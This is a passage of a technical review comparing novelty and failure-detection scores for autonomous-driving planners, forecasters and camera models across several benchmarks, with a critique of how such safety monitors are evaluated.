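Results on the other planners don't show whether the contrastive loss is why distance scores work well on PLUTO. kNN does as well on GameFormer, for which Wang and colleagues mention no contrastive loss. Distance scores also work well on PlanScope, but *PlanScope* (2024) uses PLUTO as its main baseline, so this result adds little independent evidence. Besides the loss, PLUTO differs from PlanTF in its inputs and candidate trajectories. The contrastive-loss explanation remains a conjecture until someone trains PLUTO without that loss and reruns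 the detectors.

### The planner's own errors

The errors that build up in closed loop harm the driving. In the public nuPlan challenge, Karnchanachari and colleagues found that most entries scored well in open loop, but most purely learned planners did not also score well in closed loop.

These errors can't be the main reason why the scores miss unfamiliar scenes, because the scores already miss most of those scenes in open loop, where the car never leaves the recorded path. Drifting off that path also doesn't seem to harm distance scores much. If a tenth of the familiar runs drifted so far that they scored below every unfamiliar one, kNN's AUROC would fall from about 76% to 68%, but it changed by only 0.05 points between open loop and the reactive mode. Either such drift is rare, or the unfamiliar runs drift as well and the two effects cancel.

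Energy's average AUROC fell by five points, and PlanTF alone accounts for half of that fall. Energy lost only about two of the five points when the car began to follow its own plans among replayed traffic. It lost the other three in the reactive mode, where the only further change is that other vehicles follow a simple formula.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that formula with a learned model of traffic. Learned planners then got higher driving scores, and rule-based planners got lower ones. The formula may produce traffic unlike any in the training recordings in both familiar and unfamiliar scenarios, which would make the two harder to tell apart. Running the detectors in nuPlan-R would show how much of the energy score's loss comes from the simulated traffic and how much from the planner's errors.

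### Features or formula?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that detection depends mainly on the structure of the learned features and less on how sophisticated the score is. Different scores performed best on their two kinds of network, a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned Vision Transformer. The Transformer's features showed much weaker neural collapse. It had also been pretrained on a large collection of other images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training.

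*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for surveillance video by changing only the score. Rashidi used four ready-made image networks, stored their features for normal video frames, and scored new frames by their distance from those features. When the new frames came from the same dataset, average AUROC was 0.707 for kNN and 0.704 for Mahalanobis. When they came from a different dataset, the averages fell to 0.505 and 0.497, about the same as guessing.

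Rashidi attributes the collapse to features that record the particular scene. The network with the best results on its own dataset also had the largest drop on others. The detector had to pick out odd events within a scene that was itself new to it, which is harder than noticing that a camera is new. A driving planner would have the same problem in an unfamiliar city if its features recorded the place.

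nuPlan gives this view qualified support. On PlanTF, PLUTO and PlanScope, the three distance scores lie within about three points of one another in open loop, while all three are 12 to 15 points lower on PlanTF than on PLUTO. There the choice of planner matters far more than the choice of distance. But on GameFormer kNN is about ten points ahead of the other two, and in the reactive mode the distance scores differ by up to seven points on a single planner.

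The flow density performs almost equally on all four planners, which is also evidence against a strong version of the claim. The features seem to determine which simple formula works, but a flexible enough formula removes most of the difference between planners.

kNN's poor performance on PlanTF is still odd, since kNN also makes no assumption about the shape of the training data. The cause could be scale. kNN usually uses Euclidean distance, so a few directions with a large spread, such as one that follows the car's speed, would determine which training scenes count as near. Mahalanobis corrects for spread but assumes that the training scenes form a single cluster. Both scores would therefore do badly if the features had unequal spread and formed several clusters.

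The latent Gaussian mixture should perform better, and in closed loop on PlanTF it leads the other two, though only by one or two points. Its open-loop result on PlanTF may be a copying error. Dividing each direction by its spread before the kNN search would test the idea without changing the planner.

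## Do the results hold for other driving models and other kinds of change?

Wang and colleagues ranked the scores on planners that take object lists and maps as input, using rare scenario types from nuPlan's own cities as the unfamiliar scenes. Other teams have tested detectors on traffic forecasters, camera images and a simulated spacecraft, where the change was a new city, fog, a strange object or a broken engine control. Only one of these tests compared probability-based scores with kNN on the same network, and kNN had no clear lead.

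### New cities and new weather

The task closest to planning is forecasting where other road users will go. In the Shifts dataset, a forecaster is trained on dry-weather drives in Moscow and tested on drives in rain, snow and other cities. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) compares a new score with earlier results on this test.

| Score on Shifts | AUROC |
|---|---|
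| RIP with behavioural cloning, 1 network | 52.8% |
| RIP with behavioural cloning, 5 networks | 52.1% |
| RIP with a deep imitative model, 1 network | 51.8% |
| RIP with a deep imitative model, 5 networks | 50.9% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture (lGMM) | 56.8% |
| Gradient norm | 71.0% |

RIP is Robust Imitative Planning, the method that Filos and colleagues built in 2020 around the disagreement between separately trained networks. Such networks should give similar answers where the training scenes settle the answer, and may drift apart elsewhere. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the M predictions from their mean:

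disagreement = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝ_m − s̄‖²

The disagreement is 0.67 if three networks place a car 31, 32 and 33 metres ahead, and 18.7 if they place it 30, 32 and 40 metres ahead.

On Shifts, going from one network to five slightly lowered the AUROC in both versions of RIP. A single network provides no disagreement to measure, so the one-network results must depend on that network's own confidence. Perhaps the extra networks didn't help because networks with the same design and training data extrapolate in much the same way. An ensemble also needs more computation, both to train the extra networks and to run them all in the car.

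### A gradient as a score

De Vita and colleagues score a scene by the size of a gradient. During training, the gradient shows how the network's parameters should change to reduce the loss on an example, and a larger gradient means that the example needs a larger correction. The team expected unfamiliar scenes to need larger corrections than familiar ones.

Computing a loss requires the right answer, and a moving car doesn't yet know the future. The team therefore had the network forecast something that had already happened. On Shifts, the score takes six steps:

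1. Cut the five seconds of observed movement, which are 25 positions, into the first 12 and the last 13.
2. Stretch each part to 25 positions by interpolation, to match the lengths that the original network takes in and puts out.
3. Pass the first part, together with the surrounding scene, through the frozen encoder.
4. Let a second decoder forecast the later part as a mixture of Gaussians. The team trained this decoder for the purpose, on the same training data.
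5. Compute the loss, −log p(later part), from what the road user really did.
6. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to h, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer, and take its length, ‖∇ₕ loss‖.

A large gradient norm should indicate an unfamiliar scene, so the score is −‖∇ₕ loss‖ under the sign convention used here. The original forecaster is unchanged, but the new decoder makes this a trained detector, like Wang and colleagues' flow.

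The loss by itself was useless, with an AUROC of 51.0%. A simple case shows how its gradient can carry different information. Suppose the decoder predicts one coordinate x as a single Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the loss is

(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ,

and its gradient with respect to the mean has size |x − μ|/σ². With σ = 1 metre and a miss of 1 metre, the loss is 0.50 and the gradient 1. With σ = 0.5 and a miss of 0.77 metres, the loss is 0.49 but the gradient is 3.1. Two forecasts with practically the same loss can therefore have very different gradients, and the longer one belongs to the forecast that was more confident. At a busy familiar junction the loss may be high just because traffic there is hard to predict. This could be part of the reason why the gradient did better, though the team didn't test it.

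The result depends heavily on where one takes the gradient. In this comparison, the gradient with respect to the last layer's input gave 71.3%, compared with 60.2% for the encoder's output and 58.7% for all the model's weights. The last-layer gradient fell to 50.6% when the team trained a network to reconstruct the whole past track instead of forecasting half of it. All of these comparisons use Shifts, and the paper mentions no separate scenes for choosing the layer, so the 71.3% may be slightly optimistic.

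The encoder came from Wiederer and colleagues' forecaster, and the lGMM uses the same encoder. The lGMM's weak result on new cities and weather therefore doesn't mean that the encoder had lost all information about them. The comparison isn't quite equal, however, because the gradient score also uses later movement to check a forecast. De Vita and colleagues didn't test MSP, energy, Mahalanobis or kNN, so nobody knows whether the gradient score would beat them on the same forecaster.

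An AUROC of 71% is still weak for an alarm. If familiar and unfamiliar scores were both normally distributed with the same spread, this AUROC would correspond to an FPR95 of about 81%.

### Held-out turns and speeds

In a second test, De Vita and colleagues changed the behaviour instead of the surroundings. They trained the forecaster HiVT three times on Argoverse, another public collection of recorded tracks: once without right turns, once without left turns and once without fast tracks. The omitted tracks then served as the unfamiliar data.

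| AUROC on Argoverse | Kernel density | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns held out | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns held out | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds held out | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

The three older detectors use HiVT's latent features. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training vector and sums the bumps. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training vectors, and an isolation forest scores a vector by how few random cuts separate it from the others. Density in feature space does fairly well on nuPlan but is close to chance on turns.

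The gradient's lead is uncertain because the direction of the score differed between datasets. On Argoverse, unfamiliar tracks often had shorter gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so many tracks, and the Argoverse results also varied more from run to run. A builder has to choose the direction of a score before seeing any unfamiliar scenes. If a score reaches 71.3% only when short gradients count as unfamiliar, it gets 28.7% when long gradients do, and the paper doesn't make clear which direction the Argoverse figures use.

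The speed test is also easy for reasons mostly unrelated to features. The team held out every track whose top speed was above the median, and a speed can be computed from the recent positions that HiVT receives. A threshold on that speed would be a natural baseline and might well beat 79.2%.

A third test uses an actual planner, trained by reinforcement learning in Highway, a simple traffic simulator. The detector learned from 10,000 runs without a collision. It then scored 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a crash, with the crash runs scored one second before impact. At intersections, the gradient score reached 96.1% and the isolation forest 67.9%. At roundabouts, they reached 95.8% and 91.1%. Every method scored above 99% on motorway merges, so that task isn't useful for ranking them.

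These figures are far higher than those on recorded traffic, probably because the change is far larger. One second before a crash, the car is often in a position that rarely occurs in 10,000 safe runs. In the recorded traffic, a new street in Tel Aviv may look much like one in Moscow when both are reduced to tracks and lanes.

### Camera images

Many driving systems plan directly from camera images, where a change of weather or place affects nearly every pixel. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested two ways of detecting such changes. One computes scores from the driving system's own network, as a post-hoc detector on a planner does. The other gives the images to a separate monitor.

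The monitor starts with a vision foundation model, a large network that other developers trained on a broad range of images for general use. Keser and colleagues passed the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, through the frozen model and fitted a probability density to the resulting vectors. A new image's familiarity score is its density under this fit. They tried five ways of scoring the vectors, from the average similarity to all training images up to a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the vectors to a standard Gaussian.

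For comparison, they took seven older scores from a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. The unfamiliar images showed real obstacles on the road, objects inserted by an image generator, dense artificial fog, or artificial rain. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for five of the seven scores and two of the monitors.

| Score | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Fog | Rain |
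|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Maximum logit | 56 | 56 | 63 | 62 |
| Entropy | 60 | 61 | 64 | 70 |
| kNN | 68 | 49 | 57 | 42 |
| GradNorm (size of a gradient) | 80 | 45 | 98 | 99 |
| CLIP features, Gaussian mixture | 90 | 89 | 85 | 85 |
| Grounding DINO features, normalizing flow | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The scores read from the segmentation network do not follow the nuPlan order. Entropy, the weakest score on the planners, beats kNN on three of the four changes. In rain, kNN falls below 50%, so rainy images tended to lie closer to the training images than ordinary new images did.

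I wouldn't take the four numbers in the energy row as evidence against energy on planners. Energy is a smoothed maximum of the logits, so it is odd that the maximum logit carries some information in every test and energy carries none. The cause may be how the pixel scores are combined into one score per image, a step that a planner's candidate trajectories don't require.

Like De Vita and colleagues' gradient score, GradNorm is excellent at detecting some changes but worse than guessing on another. One could not predict this difference from the familiar data.

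The separate monitors did much better, but how much better depends on which features are combined with which formula. With Grounding DINO's features, the average similarity to the training images detected inserted objects with an AUROC of 60%, a Gaussian mixture with 76% and the flow with 99%. With features from the largest convolutional version of CLIP, all five formulas scored 93% or 94% on the same images. Similarly, the flow-matching detector on nuPlan gained most over the simple scores where those did badly. But with the CLIP features, the flow was the worst of the five formulas on real obstacles, at 88% against 93% or 94% for the others.

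Artificial weather also makes the task look easier than it is. At the FPR95 threshold, the best monitor missed no dense-fog images but missed 36% of light-fog images. It detected every image in an artificial rain set with drops on the lens, but missed about a third of the images from real rainy drives, where the lens stayed clear.

Images from India were almost perfectly separable from Cityscapes images, and most monitors had an FPR95 of zero. New places were much harder to detect on Shifts, probably because a forecaster's input doesn't include the vegetation, light and camera differences that distinguish images from different countries.

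For the same reason, a camera monitor can't replace a score on a planner like PLUTO. Fog triggers the monitor even if the perception software still finds every vehicle and gives the planner an ordinary object list. Conversely, the monitor could miss a car coming the wrong way down a sunny street, because each part of the picture is familiar and only the arrangement is wrong. The monitor also needs its own large network.

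Keser and colleagues found some link between their monitor's alarms and errors. Discarding the three quarters of the Indian images that looked least familiar raised the segmentation network's overlap with the correct labels from 43.6% to 49.4% on the rest.

Among detectors that learn from images alone, distance and density methods have also performed better than image-reconstruction methods under simulated weather and adversarial attacks (small changes computed to fool a network). This is consistent with the nuPlan ranking, but the comparison doesn't include the probability-based scores.

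### Faults that no single scene reveals

The changes so far all alter the network's input at a given moment. A car can also respond differently to its commands, for example on ice or with worn brakes, while each scene on its own looks normal. Mittag and colleagues tested this kind of change in LunarLander, a small simulation in which a program lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and then tested them on 20 flights with each of nine faults.

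| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on all sensors | Time-series features | 99.9% |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 99.8% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 99.9% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 99.7% |
| Engine control stuck | Kernel density | 91.9% |
| All movements amplified | Dynamics model | 92.7% |
| Amplification that builds up slowly | Dynamics model | 86.9% |
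| Readings that arrive late | Dynamics model | 69.7% |
| Movements amplified only while the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 63.6% |

The time-series detector computes statistics such as the average, slope and variance over a moving window. The dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and the chosen action. It samples many predictions and uses the error of the closest one as its score, which keeps ordinary randomness from raising an alarm.

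On average over the nine faults, the dynamics model scored 87.4%, the time-series features 83.9%, kernel density 73.0%, ensemble disagreement 72.0% and Mahalanobis 64.9%. Mahalanobis ranked sixth of eight, though it scored 98.1% on the sudden shift. The average depends heavily on the mix of faults, and Mahalanobis would have ranked much higher if more of them had been sudden shifts.

Late readings are the clearest example of a fault that a distance score can't detect. Every delayed state is a real state from a normal flight, so it lies among the stored ones. The fault appears only when the state is compared with the action that preceded it. All seven ready-made scores on nuPlan are computed from one planning step at a time. PLUTO's input also leaves out the car's own history, so it would be especially hard to detect from PLUTO's features that a car has begun to brake poorly.

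Plain prediction error worked for the spacecraft dynamics model but was no better than chance in De Vita and colleagues' forecasting test. A likely reason is that the spacecraft obeys nearly fixed physics, while a driver at a junction may do any of several normal things. A car's response to its own steering and brakes is more like the spacecraft's motion, so adding a dynamics model to a planner's detector could be useful even if it can't detect unusual traffic.

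The size of the fault matters as much as its kind. The dynamics model's AUROC was 60.8% when all movements were 15% too large and 92.7% when they were 2.2 times their normal size. A single AUROC for "changed dynamics" or "fog" is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with the strength of the change.

Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector's score can reflect elapsed time rather than novelty. On flights without any fault, the scores of five detectors, including Mahalanobis, separated late steps from early ones with AUROCs of 64% to 68%. To avoid crediting detectors for this, the team compared each faulty flight with a normal one at the same time steps. The Highway test could have the same weakness, because De Vita and colleagues specify when they score the crashes but not when they score the safe runs.

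CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, had the worst average in LunarLander, at 49.5%. In traffic forecasting, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports better results for a version whose thresholds depend on the driving context, with shorter delays and fewer false alarms than classic baselines. CUSUM's poor result in LunarLander may therefore be due more to the chosen statistic than to accumulation itself.

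LunarLander's state has only eight numbers, and the detectors' inputs are those numbers or short sequences of them, not a network's latent features. Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as a worked example of their framework. The link between the kind of fault and the kind of detector is the useful part for driving, and it follows from what each detector compares.

### Which parts of the nuPlan ranking recur

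On average, distance scores beat probability-based ones on nuPlan. Outside nuPlan, only the segmentation test compares the two types on a single driving network, and there kNN beats energy on two changes and loses on two. This split doesn't support the nuPlan result, but it is too little evidence to overturn it. The lead of the distance scores is therefore a finding about four related planners on one dataset, and it may not hold for other kinds of planner.

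The advantage of flexible density models has better support. A flow did best on nuPlan and with Grounding DINO's features, and kernel density beat Mahalanobis in LunarLander. In each case, the model that could fit irregularly shaped data did better than one that assumes a single bell-shaped cloud or compares images with an average. The CLIP results on real obstacles are an exception.

The ranking of the scores was unstable in all of these tests. On nuPlan the best simple score depended on the planner, and in the other tests it depended on the kind of change, even though the network stayed the same. Testing on one kind of unfamiliar scene is therefore a poor way to choose a detector, however large the test. A test set with several kinds of change at several strengths would be more informative, even if each part were small.

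### Energy against kNN on a camera-based planner

No one seems to have compared energy and kNN on the same end-to-end planner, a network that goes from camera images to a trajectory, though this is the most obvious next comparison. Research on monitoring such planners has mostly tried to predict failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attached a trained monitor to three planners, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, on 220 simulated routes. They compared it with three other monitors, which check how steady recent plans are or how the plan would fare if the traffic moved differently, but not with any of the standard novelty scores. Advani and colleagues also left out kNN and energy in their audit of VAD.

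VAD outputs one trajectory for each driving command, and the command, such as "turn left", selects which one to follow, so there is no set of competing logits from which to compute an energy score. A planner that rates many candidate trajectories would suit the comparison better.

kNN has a different difficulty, since an end-to-end planner offers several quite different places to read. Advani and colleagues alone used image features, features of a bird's-eye view and the planner's final planning vector. The image features should react strongly to fog or a new country, while the planning vector may have discarded both. A fair comparison would report each of these separately.

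Fail2Drive's paired routes would suit such a test because recognising the town would not help a detector there. They would also allow a direct comparison between a planner's own features and a separate foundation-model monitor. Keser and colleagues made that comparison only for segmentation.

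## Does an unfamiliar scene mean a bad plan?

A planner can often plan well in a kind of scene it never trained on, and it can crash in a kind it trained on thousands of times. Recognising unfamiliar scenes is therefore a separate ability from recognising bad plans, and the nuPlan ranking of the seven ready-made scores measures only how well they recognise unfamiliar scenes. So far, novelty scores have predicted planners' bad plans poorly, and monitors trained on examples of failure have done clearly better.

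### Unfamiliar input and faulty output

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A good monitor rejects every input for which the model's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer Ω(x). Whether an input is unfamiliar depends only on the training data, so two networks trained on the same images have the same unfamiliar inputs but can make different errors.

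They simulated a perfect novelty detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two networks for each set. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

A perfect novelty detector would also reject correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error. Among real monitors, Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images.

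The argument is stronger for planners, because a planner can find a good path through an unfamiliar scene, whereas a classifier can't correctly label an image of a class it doesn't know. In Canevaro and colleagues' tests in new cities, PLUTO avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of the non-reactive runs. If a detector flagged all of those scenes, only about one alarm in nine would come from a run with an at-fault collision, though the car barely moved in many of the other runs.

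However, errors are less easy to count for planners, which weakens part of the case for judging monitors on errors. A scene has many good plans, so Ω(x) is not a single answer. Evaluators must decide whether an error means straying from the human driver's path, colliding in simulation or leaving the road, and a monitor may do well on one definition and badly on another.

Counting errors also leaves out how much useful service is lost to alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), a companion paper from the same group, proposes three measures: how much danger a monitor removes, how much danger remains, and how much useful service is lost. A monitor that stopped the car in every scene would score perfectly on remaining danger but terribly on lost service.

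### Errors that matter to the plan

An error can also be harmless. Suppose the planner expects a car in the next lane to go straight on. The forecast is equally wrong whether the car turns away or into the planner's lane, but the error is dangerous only in the second case. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) built a detector that reacts only to dangerous errors.

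The forecaster samples many possible futures for each road user, and the planner computes the cost of its plan in each one. A higher cost means a worse or less safe outcome. The car then measures the actual cost as it drives. With 100 predicted costs, the detector might raise an alarm when the actual cost is at least as high as 96 of them.

They tested it on 2,568 short stretches of nuPlan driving, 3.5% of which they had labelled by hand as containing a harmful forecast error. The cost-based detector reached an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 69.3% for a detector that reacted to any movement the forecaster had considered unlikely. On recordings of human driving without collisions, the second detector flagged 58.5% of the stretches, while the cost-based detector flagged about 6%.

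A simple time-to-collision threshold reached 86.4%, so much of the improvement comes from measuring danger instead of novelty. The cost-based detector also works only once the other car starts to behave unexpectedly, whereas a novelty score is available immediately.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers some evidence that wrong forecasts cause bad plans. The researchers read driving models' internal predictions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's features. In near-collisions, the models responded to the critical vehicle too late. When the researchers replaced wrong internal predictions with correct ones, the models often changed course or speed and produced safer plans.

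### Is a safe run in an unfamiliar scene luck?

Wang and colleagues combine both targets. Their novelty detector judges the scene, a second module judges the plan, and together they sort scenes into four groups:

| Scene | Plan | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Certain | Safe | Going straight through a junction |
| Familiar | Uncertain | Unsafe | A left turn in dense traffic, where PlanScope collided |
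| Unfamiliar | Certain | Unsafe | A turn across traffic without a protecting signal |
| Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Unsafe | A drop-off area, where the planned path left the road |

Guérin and colleagues would object to the third row, because a monitor that rejects good plans makes the system less useful without making it safer. But Wang and colleagues argue that such scenes are still hazardous even if no violation follows immediately.

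This reply is partly right. If a planner would crash in 10% of slightly different versions of a scene, a single simulation still ends safely nine times out of ten. But the same is true of familiar scenes, so this justifies treating unfamiliar scenes differently only if their hidden risk is higher. In Fail2Drive's paired routes, driving models succeeded less often on the novel route than on its counterpart. That suggests the risk is higher on average, but it doesn't mean that every unfamiliar scene is unsafe.

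The hidden risk can also be measured, though Wang and colleagues don't report measuring it. One could run each unfamiliar scene many times with small changes to the traffic and the car's starting position, then count the violations. A scene that stayed safe in a hundred varied runs would be hard to call hazardous.

### Predicting collisions on nuPlan

The second module predicts whether a plan will lead to an at-fault collision or take the car off the drivable area. Because closed-loop labels weren't available for training, Wang and colleagues made substitute labels from geometry. They cover the car with circles of radius R and measure the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The penalties are

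collision penalty = max(0, exp(R − d) − 1)

off-road penalty = max(0, R − d).

With R = 1 metre, a circle centre half a metre from an obstacle gets a collision penalty of 0.65. A centre half a metre inside the obstacle (d = −0.5) gets 3.48, so the penalty rises steeply as the overlap grows. At the same distances from the road edge, the off-road penalties are 0.5 and 1.5. The team adds up the penalties over the circles, averages the total over time, and labels a trajectory as a violation if the result exceeds a threshold.

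The table shows how well three scores predicted real violations in simulation. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the four planners.

| Score | Collision, non-reactive | Off-road, non-reactive | Collision, reactive | Off-road, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 59.92 | 59.93 | 65.71 | 67.07 |
| Trained module alone | 68.18 | 77.02 | 72.12 | 78.58 |
| Module and energy combined | 72.73 | 77.51 | 75.74 | 79.46 |

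The energy score predicts violations only weakly. The trained module does better in every column, and its lead is largest for departures from the road. Even the combined score, at the threshold that catches 95% of collisions in the reactive mode, also flags 58% of the runs without a collision.

One result inflates the benefit of adding energy. On GameFormer in the non-reactive mode, energy alone predicted collisions with an AUROC of 52.93%, barely better than guessing. Adding it still raised the module's AUROC from 62.96% to 74.44%. Combining two independent, normally distributed scores with AUROCs of 52.93% and 62.96% should give about 63%. On the other three planners, adding energy raised the AUROC by an average of 2.2 points.

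The comparison includes no distance score. kNN, Mahalanobis and lGMM scores recognise rare scenario types better than energy does, but they may not be better at predicting violations, and nobody seems to have tested this on these planners. A direct geometric check would be another useful baseline, because a car can compute much the same penalties from its plan, the obstacles and the map without a trained network. PLUTO's rule check already does something similar.

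### What the 90.53% recall counts

Wang and colleagues report that the full system catches 90.53% of unsafe scenes in the reactive mode, compared with 65.73% for energy and 55.29% for the lGMM. They count every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, whatever the car did in it. Familiar scenes with violations contribute 1.16 of the 90.53 points. Unfamiliar scenes contribute the other 89.37, of which 78.64 come from scenes with uncertain plans and 10.73 from scenes with certain plans. The figure therefore mostly measures how many unfamiliar scenes the system flags.

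The team reports no false-alarm rate beside it. A system that flagged every scene would have a recall of 100%.

The breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the team's definitions. In this count, "uncertain" is supposed to mean that a driving violation occurred. The unsafe set contains every unfamiliar scene, so 78.64% of that set is at least 78.64% of the unfamiliar scenes. That would mean the planners collided or left the road in nearly four out of five scenes of rare types. In the harder new cities, PlanTF and PLUTO had at-fault collisions in only 14% and 11% of the non-reactive runs, although those figures don't count runs where the car left the road without colliding.

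A more plausible reading is that "uncertain" means the second module raised an alarm. Suppose the module uses the thresholds that catch 95% of violations. Its collision alarm then goes off in 57.97% of the runs without a collision, and its off-road alarm in 52.78% of the runs that stay on the road. If the two alarms are independent, at least one goes off in

1 − 0.42 × 0.47 = 80%

of harmless runs, close to the 78.64% in the breakdown. The novelty detector, at its usual threshold, catches 38.5% of unfamiliar scenes. It would catch about 8 of the remaining 20 points, compared with 10.73 in the paper.

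On these assumptions the system reaches a recall of about 88%, but it raises an alarm in roughly four out of five harmless *familiar* scenes. Wang and colleagues don't state their thresholds, so the match may be a coincidence. They acknowledge that the method may flag more scenes than traditional methods, and suggest using its output as extra information for the car's other decision-making software.

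### An audit of monitors that read internal features

Both of Wang and colleagues' modules rest on the assumption that a monitor works better when it uses the planner's internal features. Advani and colleagues tested this assumption on two networks in September 2026. For each, they checked whether novelty correlates with errors, whether a small trained network can predict errors from internal features, and whether those features improve a monitor that already uses the network's outputs.

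The first network tested was LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes from seven cameras. A frame counts as a failure if the drawn lanes are on average more than half a metre from the real ones. Novelty did correlate with errors in this network. A Gaussian mixture fitted to its features predicted failures with an AUROC of 67.9% on image features and 72.9% on bird's-eye-view features. A monitor trained on both kinds of feature reached 78.0%, but one trained only on the shape of the drawn lanes and the network's confidence in them reached 82.5%.

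The second network was the camera-based planner VAD, tested on 5,119 recorded frames. A plan counted as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it hit someone the human driver avoided. By this definition, 31% of the plans failed. The novelty scores did about as well as guessing on this set of frames.

That result is weaker evidence against novelty scores in general than it looks. The team averaged VAD's features over the whole image or the whole bird's-eye grid, which can hide something unusual in one small area. On LaneSegNet, keeping the cameras separate and using only the lower part of each image had raised the image score from 63.6% to 67.9%. The team also didn't try kNN or compute any novelty score on VAD's planning features, which are closest to the trajectory.

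The planning features did predict failures once a monitor was trained on examples. The table's first results column is for a monitor that uses VAD's 512 planning features. The second is for one that uses only 24 numbers describing the car's own state, the driving command and the planned trajectory. All figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Failure | Planning features | State, command and trajectory | Both |
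|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 m from the human path, or a collision | 84.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Over 2 m from the human path | 86.8 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Over 1 m to the side of the human path | 87.5 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Final heading more than 10° off | 91.0 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 70.5 | 70.3 | – |
| Touching the road boundary | 78.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 |

Adding the planning features to the 24 numbers never produced a gain that the team could distinguish from chance. If a monitor discards the fifth of plans it rates riskiest, the failure rate among the rest falls from 31.4% to 20.0% with the planning features, 17.1% with the 24 numbers and 17.6% with both.

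Whether looking inside the planner appears to help depends on the baseline. On the first kind of failure, a monitor using the planning features reached 84.4%, compared with 81.5% for one using only the trajectory and the command, and 75.3% for one using only the car's state and the command. From these two comparisons alone, a team would have concluded that looking inside the planner helps.

### The circularity objection

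The 24 numbers arguably have an unfair advantage. The first four kinds of failure compare the planned trajectory with the human driver's, and the monitor is given one of the two, the planned trajectory. A fast plan covers more ground in three seconds, so a small error in speed puts it metres away from where the human driver was. After three seconds, 79.2% of the plans were more than a metre too far ahead or behind, compared with 31.5% that were more than a metre to the side.

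Advani and colleagues added the last two kinds of failure to meet this objection. Whether a plan comes within a metre of another road user depends on where that road user will be, and whether it touches the road boundary depends on the map. The 24 numbers contain neither. VAD's features could contain both, so they should have helped most here, but they only matched the 24 numbers on the first kind of failure and did worse on the second. Using the features of the 32 most confidently detected road users didn't help either, at 69.7%.

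This answers the objection fairly well, though it doesn't prove that the features contain no extra information. The monitors were small networks, and one with 536 inputs can do worse than one with 24 because it has more to learn from the same data. The monitors were also mediocre at predicting close passes with any input, so a better one might still find useful information in the features. And VAD never drove in these tests, so a plan that touched the boundary might have been corrected a moment later.

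Some of the high AUROCs also arise because the monitors distinguish turns, where heading errors are common, from straight driving. On strongly curved paths alone, every monitor was close to chance at detecting heading errors, and the best AUROC for sideways errors fell to about 70%.

### Two monitors trained on internal features

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result. Their monitor learns to predict collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. It gives each internal vector a risk value ℓ with a linear formula. There is one formula for vectors about road users, one for those about the car itself and one for those about the map. The values then combine into

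risk = log( average of exp(ℓ) ).

This formula gives a single high ℓ more influence on the result than a plain average would. With 50 vectors, one at ℓ = 5 and the rest at 0, the plain average is 0.1 but this formula gives 1.37.

The table compares it in closed loop with the best of three other monitors on each planner. For all three planners, the best of these was temporal consistency, which measures how much the car's recent plans and controls change.

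| AUROC (%) | Temporal consistency | Trained on internal features |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 71.5 | 83.3 |
| UniAD | 75.1 | 86.8 |
| VAD | 81.0 | 85.3 |

These baselines aren't comparable with the audit's. Liang and colleagues trained their own monitor on recorded failures from 132 routes, but describe the rivals as scores calculated from plans, controls and predicted traffic. Their monitor's gain could therefore come from learning what failures look like, whether or not it has access to the planner's internals. That would be consistent with the audit, where both monitors had the same training and access to the internals added no clear benefit.

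An adaptation of Farid and colleagues' detector, one of the competing methods, scored between 49.6% and 63.9%. This is consistent with the 94.6% in the original study, which was for recognising a harmful forecast error as it happened. Predicting a crash two seconds ahead is a different and harder task.

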